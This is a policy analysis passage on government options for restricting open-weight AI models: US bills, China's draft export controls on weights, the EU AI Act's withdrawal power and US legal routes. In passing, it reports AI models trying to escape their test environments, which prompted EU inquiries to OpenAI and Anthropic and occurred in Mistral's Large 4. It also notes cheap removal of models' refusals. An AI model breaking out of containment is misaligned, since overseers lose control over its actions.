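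Putting a model out of everyone's reach is harder than removing Huawei equipment, because crews could in principle find and dismantle every Huawei radio in the country, but nobody can find every copy of Kimi K2.5. The chairmen's argument for acting early is therefore stronger than the Huawei comparison suggests. But acting early would have to mean stopping a release, which they don't propose and which Washington can't order in China.

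The danger also differs, because a telecoms supplier usually provides updates and repairs after the sale, which could give it access to the network. Moonshot has no such access to a copy of Kimi running on an American server. The model could still contain a hidden behaviour, but Moonshot would have had to put it in before publication, because the file doesn't change afterwards.

The chairmen's warning about dependence is more convincing. They report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its best models. A company can keep running the version it has under the old licence, but it may not get the next one on the same terms, and an old model quickly loses value when competitors can use a better one.

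The chairmen's other example, the Chinese drone maker DJI, may be closer to how a restriction on AI models would work. Police forces and farmers across the country were already using DJI's drones when the federal government moved in December 2025 to restrict new foreign-made drone models and components. A rule on Chinese AI would likewise mostly affect future releases.

### The defence bill and the new Congress

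Congress passes a defence bill at the end of each year, and members often attach unrelated measures to it because it nearly always becomes law. In November 2026 the main AI proposals for it concerned chips. Lau and colleagues list provisions from four bills on chip exports, none of which is a bill on open weights. Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding some restrictions. One of the four bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. That could delay Chinese open-weight models for longer than the Commerce Department's November rule, because a later administration couldn't simply withdraw it.

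The House report's proposed ban on government use would fit well in a defence bill, as the 2018 ban on Huawei equipment did. The report came out late in the drafting of this year's bill, so next year's is a more realistic target.

Bills that haven't passed will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers, with majorities that Lau and colleagues put at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. As Republicans, Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships. The House has to re-create its select committees in each new Congress, so the new majority will have to decide whether to keep the one on China.

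Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, where the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would probably return.

The new leaders have said more about investigations than about legislation. Democrats plan to examine Nvidia and the administration's decisions on chip exports, AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. Open weights aren't among the topics that Lau and colleagues list from incoming chairs' statements. An investigation of chip sales to China could still produce evidence about how Moonshot or Alibaba trained its models, which could revive the arguments from July.

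More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, which gives Congress a reason to act on AI in some form. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. If deployment included publishing weights, as it does in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, that power would be close to a licence (degree 5).

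To pass such a law, Democrats need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. Hawley would be an obvious ally on testing, and Republicans who worry about China might support limits on Chinese models in government. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has more than two dozen members from both parties, who intend to help write AI bills. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, they also intend to find out what happened and inform Congress's response.

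## China's October 2026 draft export controls

Unlike the US Congress, the Chinese government can order Chinese companies to keep their weights private. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed requiring companies to get an export licence before sending the weights of leading Chinese models abroad. Licences for open releases would be automatic, so the rule would change little at first, but officials could tighten it later by ending automatic licensing.

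### What the ministries want to control

The ministries published the draft on 16 October as Announcement No. 48 and took comments until 15 November. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export (prohibited) or may export only under licence (restricted). *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, lists six of the AI entries as prohibited and 17 as restricted.

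The draft was still a proposal on 3 December, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer published *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The previous revision of the catalogue, described in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025), went from draft to final text between 2 January and 15 July 2025. At the same pace, the ministries would finish the AI controls in late April 2027.

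The entry that matters most for open weights covers the core technology of large models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), that means weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for training and running models efficiently. The entry applies to a model that meets any one of three tests.

| Test | Chinese models that meet it |
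|---|---|
| Trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | None released by 20 October; the largest used about a fifth of that |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Among the world's ten best | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and others depending on the ranking |

ChinaTalk took the first two rows from Epoch AI's estimates. South Reviews, a Chinese magazine, put DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the top ten, although its 1.6 trillion parameters are below the size limit.

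The ranking test is the hardest to apply. ChinaTalk reports that a model could qualify on overall performance, specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and that the draft does not name a body to do the ranking. A cheap model that many people use could therefore need a licence even if dozens of others were more capable.

A model trained on "important data", a protected category under Chinese law, would need a licence whatever its size. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal points out that this requirement could apply even if the data never left China. The draft exempts important data that is lawfully public. It also exempts models that meet several safety conditions and whose training data is no more than 0.1 percent important data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) implies that a model would have to both use important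 data and exceed the size limit to need a licence, but ChinaTalk and the law firm treat these as separate tests.

The prohibited category could be a bigger problem for open-weight models that are good at hacking. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it includes AI-driven technology that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if the technology meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists escaping from sandboxes and self-replication among the relevant abilities. It is unclear whether this entry could cover general-purpose models or only purpose-built tools. GLM-5.3 is already public, so the rule would not affect it. But if a successor fell under the entry, Zhipu could not get a licence of any kind, and publishing the weights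 abroad would be illegal.

### Whether posting weights is an export

The ministry's general test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. When Moonshot uploads weights to Hugging Face, a file moves to an American company's site and people everywhere may use it. That looks like an export, but the proposal complicates the answer by excluding technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. It also promises automatic licences for making AI technology open source.

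Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft rule would exempt models that developers have already released and give future releases automatic licences. Posting weights would then count as an export, and developers would have to file before posting them.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mention only the exclusion for technology in the public domain. A developer might argue from that exclusion that no release needs a licence, because the weights become public as soon as they are online. Caixin's reading is more convincing, because an automatic licence for open releases would have no purpose if they needed no licence. ChinaTalk also notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

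The draft refers to open source, but hardly any leading Chinese model would qualify for the automatic licence if the ministry applied the Open Source Initiative's strict definition. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, described DeepSeek's latest release as open source, so officials probably use the term in the usual, looser sense. It is also unclear how the ministry would treat weights posted only on a Chinese site, where foreigners could still download them.

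The same model would get different treatment depending on how its developer delivered it.

| What the developer does with a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | No licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence, on Caixin's reading |
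| Gives unpublished weights to one foreign customer | Licence, probably not automatic |

Moonshot would therefore need officials' consent to give an unpublished model to a bank in Singapore, but would only have to file a form to publish the model worldwide. The American export rule of January 2025 was similarly lenient towards publication. A developer that wants to avoid dealing with the ministry altogether would find it simpler to keep its model closed and sell access than to transfer or publish it.

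### How automatic the licence would be

A ministry spokesperson said automatic licensing would let exports proceed once registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Akin cautions that the ministry hasn't released all the details. Colville asks whether the result will be a little more paperwork or a new way to control Chinese open-source AI.

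How restrictive the draft is depends on whether officials may delay or refuse a filing. If they must accept it, the rule is close to a duty to disclose (degree 1), since the developer has to tell the government about a release but doesn't need its approval. If they may refuse, the rule requires a licence before publication (degree 5). Officials could move from disclosure to licensing by removing open releases from the list of automatic cases, which would be much quicker than designing a new system.

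Although the list is still a draft, companies have had to register since 16 October before exporting any technology on it, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions. Registration applies when a company sells or licenses a technology abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. Companies must decide for themselves whether they are covered. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports that they must name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. A developer that posts weights for anyone to download can't know the first three, so the ministry would have to accept vague answers or write separate instructions.

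### Beijing's support for open models

China had good reasons to let its companies publish their models. ChinaTalk argues that openness helped Chinese developers, who trailed the American leaders, win trust, users and brand recognition abroad, though it reduced their revenue. A foreign company that refuses to send its data to China can still run Qwen on its own machines. Once programmers build products on a model, they may pay its developer for hosting or for a later version.

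Open models also serve Chinese diplomacy. The Commerce Ministry presents them as a way to help developing countries build their own AI, and the draft promises easier exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts this approach with American plans to ration advanced AI among allies. It also argues that open weights let researchers with modest budgets test a model's safety, so that risk need not be judged only by the leading laboratories. Beijing would find it awkward to make this argument while withholding its best models.

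Officials were nonetheless discussing limits by June 2026. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026), written in July, describes closed-door talks led by the Commerce Ministry and involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The US government was debating its own restrictions at the time. Trivium China, a research firm, said the two governments were squeezing the same models "from opposite ends of the pipeline".

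The October draft is near the mild end of that range for open weights. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian, a state outlet, that the ministries had kept adjusting the technical criteria and adopted many of the companies' suggestions. The outlet has an obvious reason to publish that account, but the account is consistent with the draft's special treatment of open releases. Anyone who read the July reports as news of an imminent ban was right to expect a rule but overestimated its severity.

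### Why Beijing might want the controls

The ministry says the draft controls are meant to prevent misuse. Its spokesperson warned that criminals or other non-state actors could use AI to attack critical infrastructure and government systems. The entries on malicious code and on finding software flaws fit that aim. The tests for large models fit it much less well, because training efficiency and worldwide usage are poor measures of how dangerous a model is. Automatic licences for open releases are also hard to explain if misuse is the main worry, since an open release gives an attacker more freedom than any other form of export.

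The desire to protect a technical lead fits the model tests better. ChinaTalk says the controls on frontier models, chips and computing clusters are mainly about intellectual property. In recent years, Beijing has used the catalogue for industries that China dominates, such as rare earths, magnets and battery materials. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets the battery technologies added in July 2025 as a sign that China was confident it led the world in them. The ministry also says it will remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). This suggests a competitive motive more than a safety one, because an outdated model can still be dangerous even when it is no longer worth much to a competitor.

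If Beijing's aim is to protect secrets, published weights may concern it less than training code and unpublished checkpoints. A competitor can learn a model's structure from its weights, but not how the developer prepared the data or organised the training. A government could therefore protect training methods and still let companies release the finished weights.

Good evidence also suggests that Beijing wants more control over companies that try to leave. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and in December Meta agreed to buy it. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. South Reviews describes the case as an important reason for the new rules. ChinaTalk notes that the change-of-control provision would let officials stop a similar sale under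 export law, even after a company had moved abroad. This concern explains the registration system well, but a company that publishes weights from Beijing isn't trying to escape Chinese control.

China may plausibly want the controls as leverage in bargaining with Washington, but this motive is harder to show. China added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold, which gave Beijing a say in any sale. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), sees the new draft as a sign that Beijing is building tools to control strategic exports despite a trade truce. Taiwan's United Daily News called the draft a counterattack against American limits on chips.

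The timing is consistent with China using the draft as leverage over the United States, since it came three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington and a month before Trump was due in Shenzhen. However, drafting began in the first half of the year, according to Yuyuan Tantian, so those meetings can at most explain when the ministries published it. The ministry denies that the draft is aimed at any country. China does use other export controls as leverage. In November it extended a pause in its controls on gallium, germanium and other materials for the United States, but only until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). Automatic licences for open models give Beijing little leverage, though a threat to end them would give it more.

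### What the developers have done

Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases and overseas licensing. It did not name the models or say how long registration took. Still, both companies appear to have completed the new registration step within a week, which is the best available evidence that officials intend to allow open releases.

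Moonshot also seems to have kept releasing open weights, since Raschka's December comparison of open-weight models includes its Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3 exceeds the size limit, but the rule would not affect copies already online. ChinaTalk points out that this exemption gives every developer a reason to publish its largest models before the rule becomes final. Many Chinese releases in early 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the companies intend to keep releasing open weights.

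Alibaba, by contrast, has kept its newest flagship model private. It had a commercial motive, because it can charge for access to a model that nobody else can host. The draft can't have required this decision, but it adds to the motive by exempting paid access from licensing. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, all of which would exceed the draft's size limit.

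Zhipu's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, well below the limit. The planned GLM-5.5 is about four times as large, so Zhipu would need a licence to publish it after the rule took effect. American safeguards against distillation and limits on overseas computing, rather than the draft rule, have delayed that model. Ding and Anderson also reported that Chinese companies were scaling back their models' hacking abilities while the draft was pending. If that continues, an open-weight model could be close to the frontier in general ability but well behind it at hacking.

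### How Chinese restrictions would affect an American ban

If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their best models, an American ban on hosting Chinese models would become less urgent, because no new ones would arrive and the old ones would lose their appeal within a year or so. A ban would also meet less resistance. The start-ups that protested in July wanted to keep access to cheap, current models, and few would fight as hard for outdated ones.

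The controls would have a larger effect on how well a licence requirement for American developers would work. NTIA objected in 2024 that US limits would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. If Chinese companies stopped, most of the remaining strong open-weight releases would come from Meta, Nvidia, Amazon, OpenAI and a few start-ups, all of which the US government can regulate. The main developer outside its jurisdiction would be France's Mistral. Requiring a licence before publication could then keep a dangerous capability out of circulation, which it can't do while Moonshot publishes a similar model within months.

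An administration might not want to use that opportunity. If China withdrew, American companies could supply the businesses and governments that had relied on Qwen and Kimi, which is the geostrategic gain that the 2025 AI Action Plan described. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) says that the draft controls could make future Chinese releases uncertain for Indian businesses. Washington would have a strong reason to encourage Meta and Nvidia to win those customers instead of making both wait for a licence.

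So far, Chinese developers are withholding weights one model at a time, for their own reasons. That makes a ban on hosting Chinese models somewhat less urgent, but Moonshot and DeepSeek together still release enough open-weight models to undercut an American licensing requirement.

### Open weights in the US-China dialogue

The two governments could also restrict publication together. After Xi's visit in September, they agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin a dialogue on AI, The National reported. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. Neither government appears to have announced a commitment on open weights by early December.

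In its explanation of the draft, the Commerce Ministry said China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading and escaping control. Open-weight models could easily come up, because publishing weights is the most obvious way for the technology to spread. Amodei and MacCarthy have both argued that rules for open models need Chinese cooperation to work. Beijing has had no established procedure for holding back a particular release, and export licensing would provide one.

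Agreeing on a threshold would be harder. China's figure of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in Biden's 2023 order, the abandoned American export rule and California's SB 53. But no Chinese model had reached it by October, so for now a joint rule based on it would restrain only American developers. Washington would probably want a test of what a model can do, such as the hacking benchmarks in its August framework. The June order allows officials to keep those benchmarks classified.

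## How the European Union could restrict a published model

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model, even if the developer has published its weights. The Commission had not publicly used this power by early December. Its best-known investigation concerns closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Many Europeans want open-weight models to stay available to reduce their dependence on American suppliers.

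### What open models are excused from

The Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers that give their models away have these duties too. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU as part of its business, even if it charges nothing. Moonshot very probably does this when it posts weights that Europeans can download.

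| Duty | Free and open-source model | The same model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Excused | Required |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Excused | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based outside it | Excused | Required |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
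| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack | Not required | Required |

The first two exemptions come from the European Commission's *Article 53* and do not apply to models with systemic risk, which are those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Developers of these models must address dangers including biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

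Some open-weight models may not qualify for the exemptions. Article 53 exempts a model only if its licence lets people use, modify and distribute it. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), Mistral's Large 4 has a modified version of a common open-source licence, and anyone who wants to offer the model to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence. That restriction makes it doubtful that the licence counts as free and open-source under the Act. If it doesn't, Mistral must provide the full documentation whatever the model's level of risk.

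For most open models, then, the Act imposes only disclosure (degree 1). Its heavier duties depend mainly on how much computing the developer used.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53. DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of the European threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, which SB 1047 would not have covered, used almost four times the European threshold.

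The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. ANI's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* (2026) gives Mistral's figure of 49 billion active parameters. Each token therefore takes 6 × 49 × 10⁹, or about 2.9 × 10¹¹, operations, and the model crosses the threshold at about 34 trillion training tokens. The model card published with the weights puts the active parameters at 52 billion, which lowers the number of tokens needed to 32 trillion.

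The same calculation works for other open-weight models, using the parameter counts in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026).

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49–52 billion | 32–34 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion |
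| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 42 billion | 40 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 42 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 104 trillion |

Kimi K3 has almost certainly crossed the threshold, because DeepSeek was already training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash probably hasn't, although it scores one point higher than the preview of Large 4 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

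Mistral has not said how many tokens it used to train Large 4, and news.at found nothing in the company's documents about how the model is classified. But Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, which is enough information for a rough estimate. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for that generation, the cluster would have reached 10²⁵ operations in about 30 days, or two months at half that rate. Large 4 is therefore probably above the threshold, unless its main training run was unusually short.

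A developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. This power matters for open-weight models because their developers often get strong results from relatively little computing.

### How a withdrawal would come about

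The Commission's AI Office would normally begin by asking the developer for documents. If the developer's response were inadequate, the office could evaluate the model itself (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure facilities for testing the most advanced models.

Article 93 of the AI Act then allows the European Commission to ask a developer to comply with some of its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

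Only the second option explicitly depends on an evaluation that found a "serious and substantiated concern". The text doesn't set this condition for a withdrawal, which must only be necessary and appropriate, like any other measure. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission presents withdrawal as a step for extreme cases. The Commission may also hold a structured dialogue with the developer first, and the developer's procedural rights would take more time.

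The Act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's permission before releasing a model, so an uncooperative developer could post the weights while officials were still evaluating the model.

Mistral's release of Large 4 shows when the Commission could act in time. The company offered a preview through its API on 6 October, planned to publish the weights on 27 October, and did so on 29 October. For 23 days the model was on the European market but its weights were still private. An order restricting its supply during those days could have kept the weights off the internet. *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* (Cybernews, 2026) reports that Mistral also let security companies and government authorities test a version with fewer safety restrictions before the release. Some European officials could therefore have raised an alarm. But those tests were voluntary, and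 the Commission would have no such period in which to act if a developer published the weights on the first day.

### Withdrawing a file that people have copied

The Act doesn't define what it means to withdraw or recall a model. Springlex's annotated edition, *Article 93 Power to request measures*, includes a definition of "making available" but none of "withdraw" or "recall". The Act defines those two words only for AI systems, the finished products that companies build around models. Withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply, while recalling it means trying to get it back from users, take it out of service or disable it.

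By analogy, Mistral could comply with a demand to withdraw Large 4 by deleting its own copy from Hugging Face and closing its API. Its licence requires companies that host the model for others to have a contract with Mistral, and Mistral might be able to end those contracts. A developer that used a fully permissive licence would not have this control over hosts.

A recall would mostly fail, because Mistral can't reach the copies that other people run. Pierre Stock, the company's vice-president of science, presents this as an advantage. He told Journal du Net that nobody could cut off access to the model, because its weights would be copied all over the internet (*Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, 2026).

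Article 93 is also addressed to providers, so it doesn't let the Commission order Hugging Face to remove copies that other people have uploaded. A volunteer who reposts the file for no commercial purpose probably isn't supplying it on the market in the Act's sense. The Commission could still discourage business use, since few European companies would want to build a product on a model that its developer had withdrawn for safety reasons. The power would therefore be mainly a de facto ban for businesses if the Commission used it after publication. Using it before publication would have much the same effect as refusing a licence (degree 5), though for one model at a time.

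### Who answers for a modified copy

Someone who modifies a model can become its provider and take on a provider's duties. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, a third is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about as much as DeepSeek needed to train V3.

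Anysphere would exceed that threshold with Composer 2. If Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the final model's computing, as the company said, then Anysphere's own training used three times as much computing as the original. Somebody who spent a few thousand dollars removing a model's refusals would fall far below the threshold. That person might be breaking other laws, but the original developer would keep the duty to manage the model's systemic risks.

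SB 1047 left the same problem to developers, whereas the EU deals with it mainly before release. Its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, focuses on safeguards and documentation before publication because developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model afterwards, as Özcan and colleagues note. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter also promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Mistral signed the code and Meta refused, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta must still meet the Act's requirements but has to demonstrate compliance another way.

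A developer that took its promise seriously would have to test the model with its refusals removed. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious hacking requests, but that is little evidence of how a copy would behave once someone has retrained it to comply.

Victims who want compensation would have to rely on other laws. The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states were due to apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control as its manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company such as Mistral could hardly rely on that exclusion. The company could argue that the person who stripped the safeguards is responsible, and a court would have to decide whether such a cheap change was substantial.

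### Why Europeans want open weights

European customers lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. No foreign government can switch off a model that a European company runs on its own machines.

Mistral uses this argument to sell its models. Its co-founder Guillaume Lample told Journal du Net that customers sometimes can't use closed models for cyber defence, or can use them only in a very limited way, whereas they would own Large 4. Independent tests partly support him. On a benchmark that asks a model to find, reproduce and patch real software flaws, the preview of Large 4 scored 82 percent, while GPT-6 Astra scored zero and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1 percent. Tom's Hardware notes that both closed models refused some of the tasks. Their scores reflect these refusals more than their ability, and approved organisations can get versions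 that refuse less. But a European hospital without that approval would still have found Mistral's model more useful.

The French state is a customer of Mistral, which signed an agreement with the armed forces ministry in January 2026. In September the company raised €3 billion, which it calls the largest equity round for a European technology company. France would have strong reasons to resist an order that stopped Mistral from publishing its best model.

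Europe still relies partly on Chinese developers for its independence from American AI suppliers. At least five Chinese open-weight models beat the preview of Mistral's Large 4 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Mistral began offering the Chinese model GLM-5.3 to its customers in August. A rule that removed all powerful open-weight models from Europe would make companies there more dependent on American suppliers, while one that covered only Chinese models would help Mistral but take stronger models away from its customers. If China's draft export controls reduced the supply of new Chinese models, Europe would need Mistral's releases even more.

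This interest doesn't rule out a restriction. Mistral admits that Large 4 could make real attacks easier. Stock told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its test environment, although the company had expected this and stopped it. If an open-weight model caused serious damage in Europe, governments that wanted independence would also want protection. They could demand action against that model and still support open weights in general, because Article 93 applies to individual models.

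### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

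The Arabic-language news site Arab48 reported on 11 October that Chinese companies were among the recipients, but the Commission named none of them. Since most leading Chinese developers publish weights, at least one open-weight provider probably received a request, though a request isn't a finding that a company has broken the law. If that provider was in the second set, officials asked it about training data and copyright, which the Act requires even developers of open models to address.

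The Commission has gone further with OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon that it had sent both companies more questions about models that escaped their test environments. She admits in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* (2026) cites unnamed people who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

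If officials struggle to get full information about closed models, they will find it even harder with open-weight ones. The Commission would probably need a public attack or its own test results to justify withdrawing a model.

Pressure from Washington may also slow it down. After the Commission decided to fine Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, Soares reports. A case against Meta's open-weight models would invite the same response. A Chinese developer would be an easier target politically, but if it had no business in Europe, the Commission would struggle to collect a fine.

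Developers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek's first R1, but not to Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or Large 4, which came out after the cutoff.

### The United Kingdom and other governments

Britain tests open-weight models but has no law that would let it stop a release. AISI took part in a joint assessment of Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, but the assessment only gave officials information, not the power to block the release. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues expected a British AI bill that year, probably with some similarities to the EU's Act, but Britain still had no such law by autumn 2026.

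No other government appears to have prominently proposed limiting the publication of weights. Özcan and colleagues found no international agreement on the subject in 2025. The declaration from that year's AI summit in Paris endorsed open-source AI for the public without treating the most advanced models separately. Its 64 signatories did not include the United States or Britain.

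## Whether a ban would survive in court and could be enforced

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to order a developer to withdraw a particular model, but no American law gives an agency that power. An administration that wanted to restrict open weights would have to rely on laws about exports, sanctions, foreign technology or government purchasing, or get a new law from Congress. Existing laws allow bans in government systems and could probably support a ban on hosting Chinese models, but they give officials little basis for stopping an American developer from publishing weights. A ban could keep very large models out of most American businesses, but the government could hardly enforce one against small models on private computers.

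| Legal route | Whom it can restrict | Main limit | Highest degree it might support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Americans who send weights abroad | The rules exclude published software | 5, on a doubtful reading |
| Entity List | Companies that supply a listed developer | It doesn't cover receiving a file | 3 |
| Emergency economic powers | Americans who deal with foreign companies | An exemption for informational materials | 3 |
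| Supply-chain rules | American hosts and users of technology from adversary countries | Probably the same exemption | 4 |
| Purchasing rules | Agencies and their contractors | They reach only government work | 2 |
| New statute | Any developer or host in American reach | The First Amendment | 5 |

### Export controls and the Entity List

Export controls apply to what leaves the country, so they can't stop Americans from downloading a Chinese model. They mainly affect American developers such as Meta and Nvidia, but the regulations exclude software its owner has already published. Harvard Law Review compares this exclusion with a similar one in sanctions law and traces both to the First Amendment's protection of access to information.

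Weights that a company still keeps on its own servers are not yet public, so the Commerce Department could in theory send Meta an "is informed" letter a week before a planned release, as it did to Anthropic over Fable 5. Meta would answer that posting the weights is publication, which the department's own regulations exclude from control. The department could try to narrow that exclusion, but it would then have to defend a restriction on publishing in court, which it has not had to do so far because of the exclusion.

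The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025. The list restricts what Americans send to a listed company, and it has had little effect on people who use Zhipu's models. On 13 June 2026, the day after the department's letter to Anthropic, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence and promoted it as a model without borders, according to an essay in Lawfare. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 in July after the break-in. Two large American coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated Zhipu's models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

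A company that downloads GLM-5.2 sends Zhipu nothing, so it needs no export licence. It would need one to supply Zhipu with advanced chips or its own unpublished technology. Adding Moonshot to the US Entity List would therefore make its next model harder to build but leave Americans free to use Kimi K3.

### Emergency powers and the TikTok rulings

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings with foreign companies after declaring a national emergency. It goes further than the Entity List because it can forbid Americans from paying or contracting with a company as well as supplying it. But the act's Berman Amendment bars the president from using these powers to regulate the import or export of informational materials in any format, including films, photographs and compact discs.

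President Trump used the act in 2020 to try to remove TikTok from American app stores. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions, partly because this exemption covered the videos and other informational material that TikTok's users were exchanging. President Biden revoked the orders in 2021 before any appeals court decided the question.

Stout expects a ban on a free model file to face the same obstacle. The government could reply that a list of numbers for a computer is nothing like a film, and no appeals court appears to have ruled on that. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June letter, argued that Fable 5 was informational material, according to Harvard Law Review. The department withdrew its controls a week after Legion sued, which removed most of the reason for a court to decide the case.

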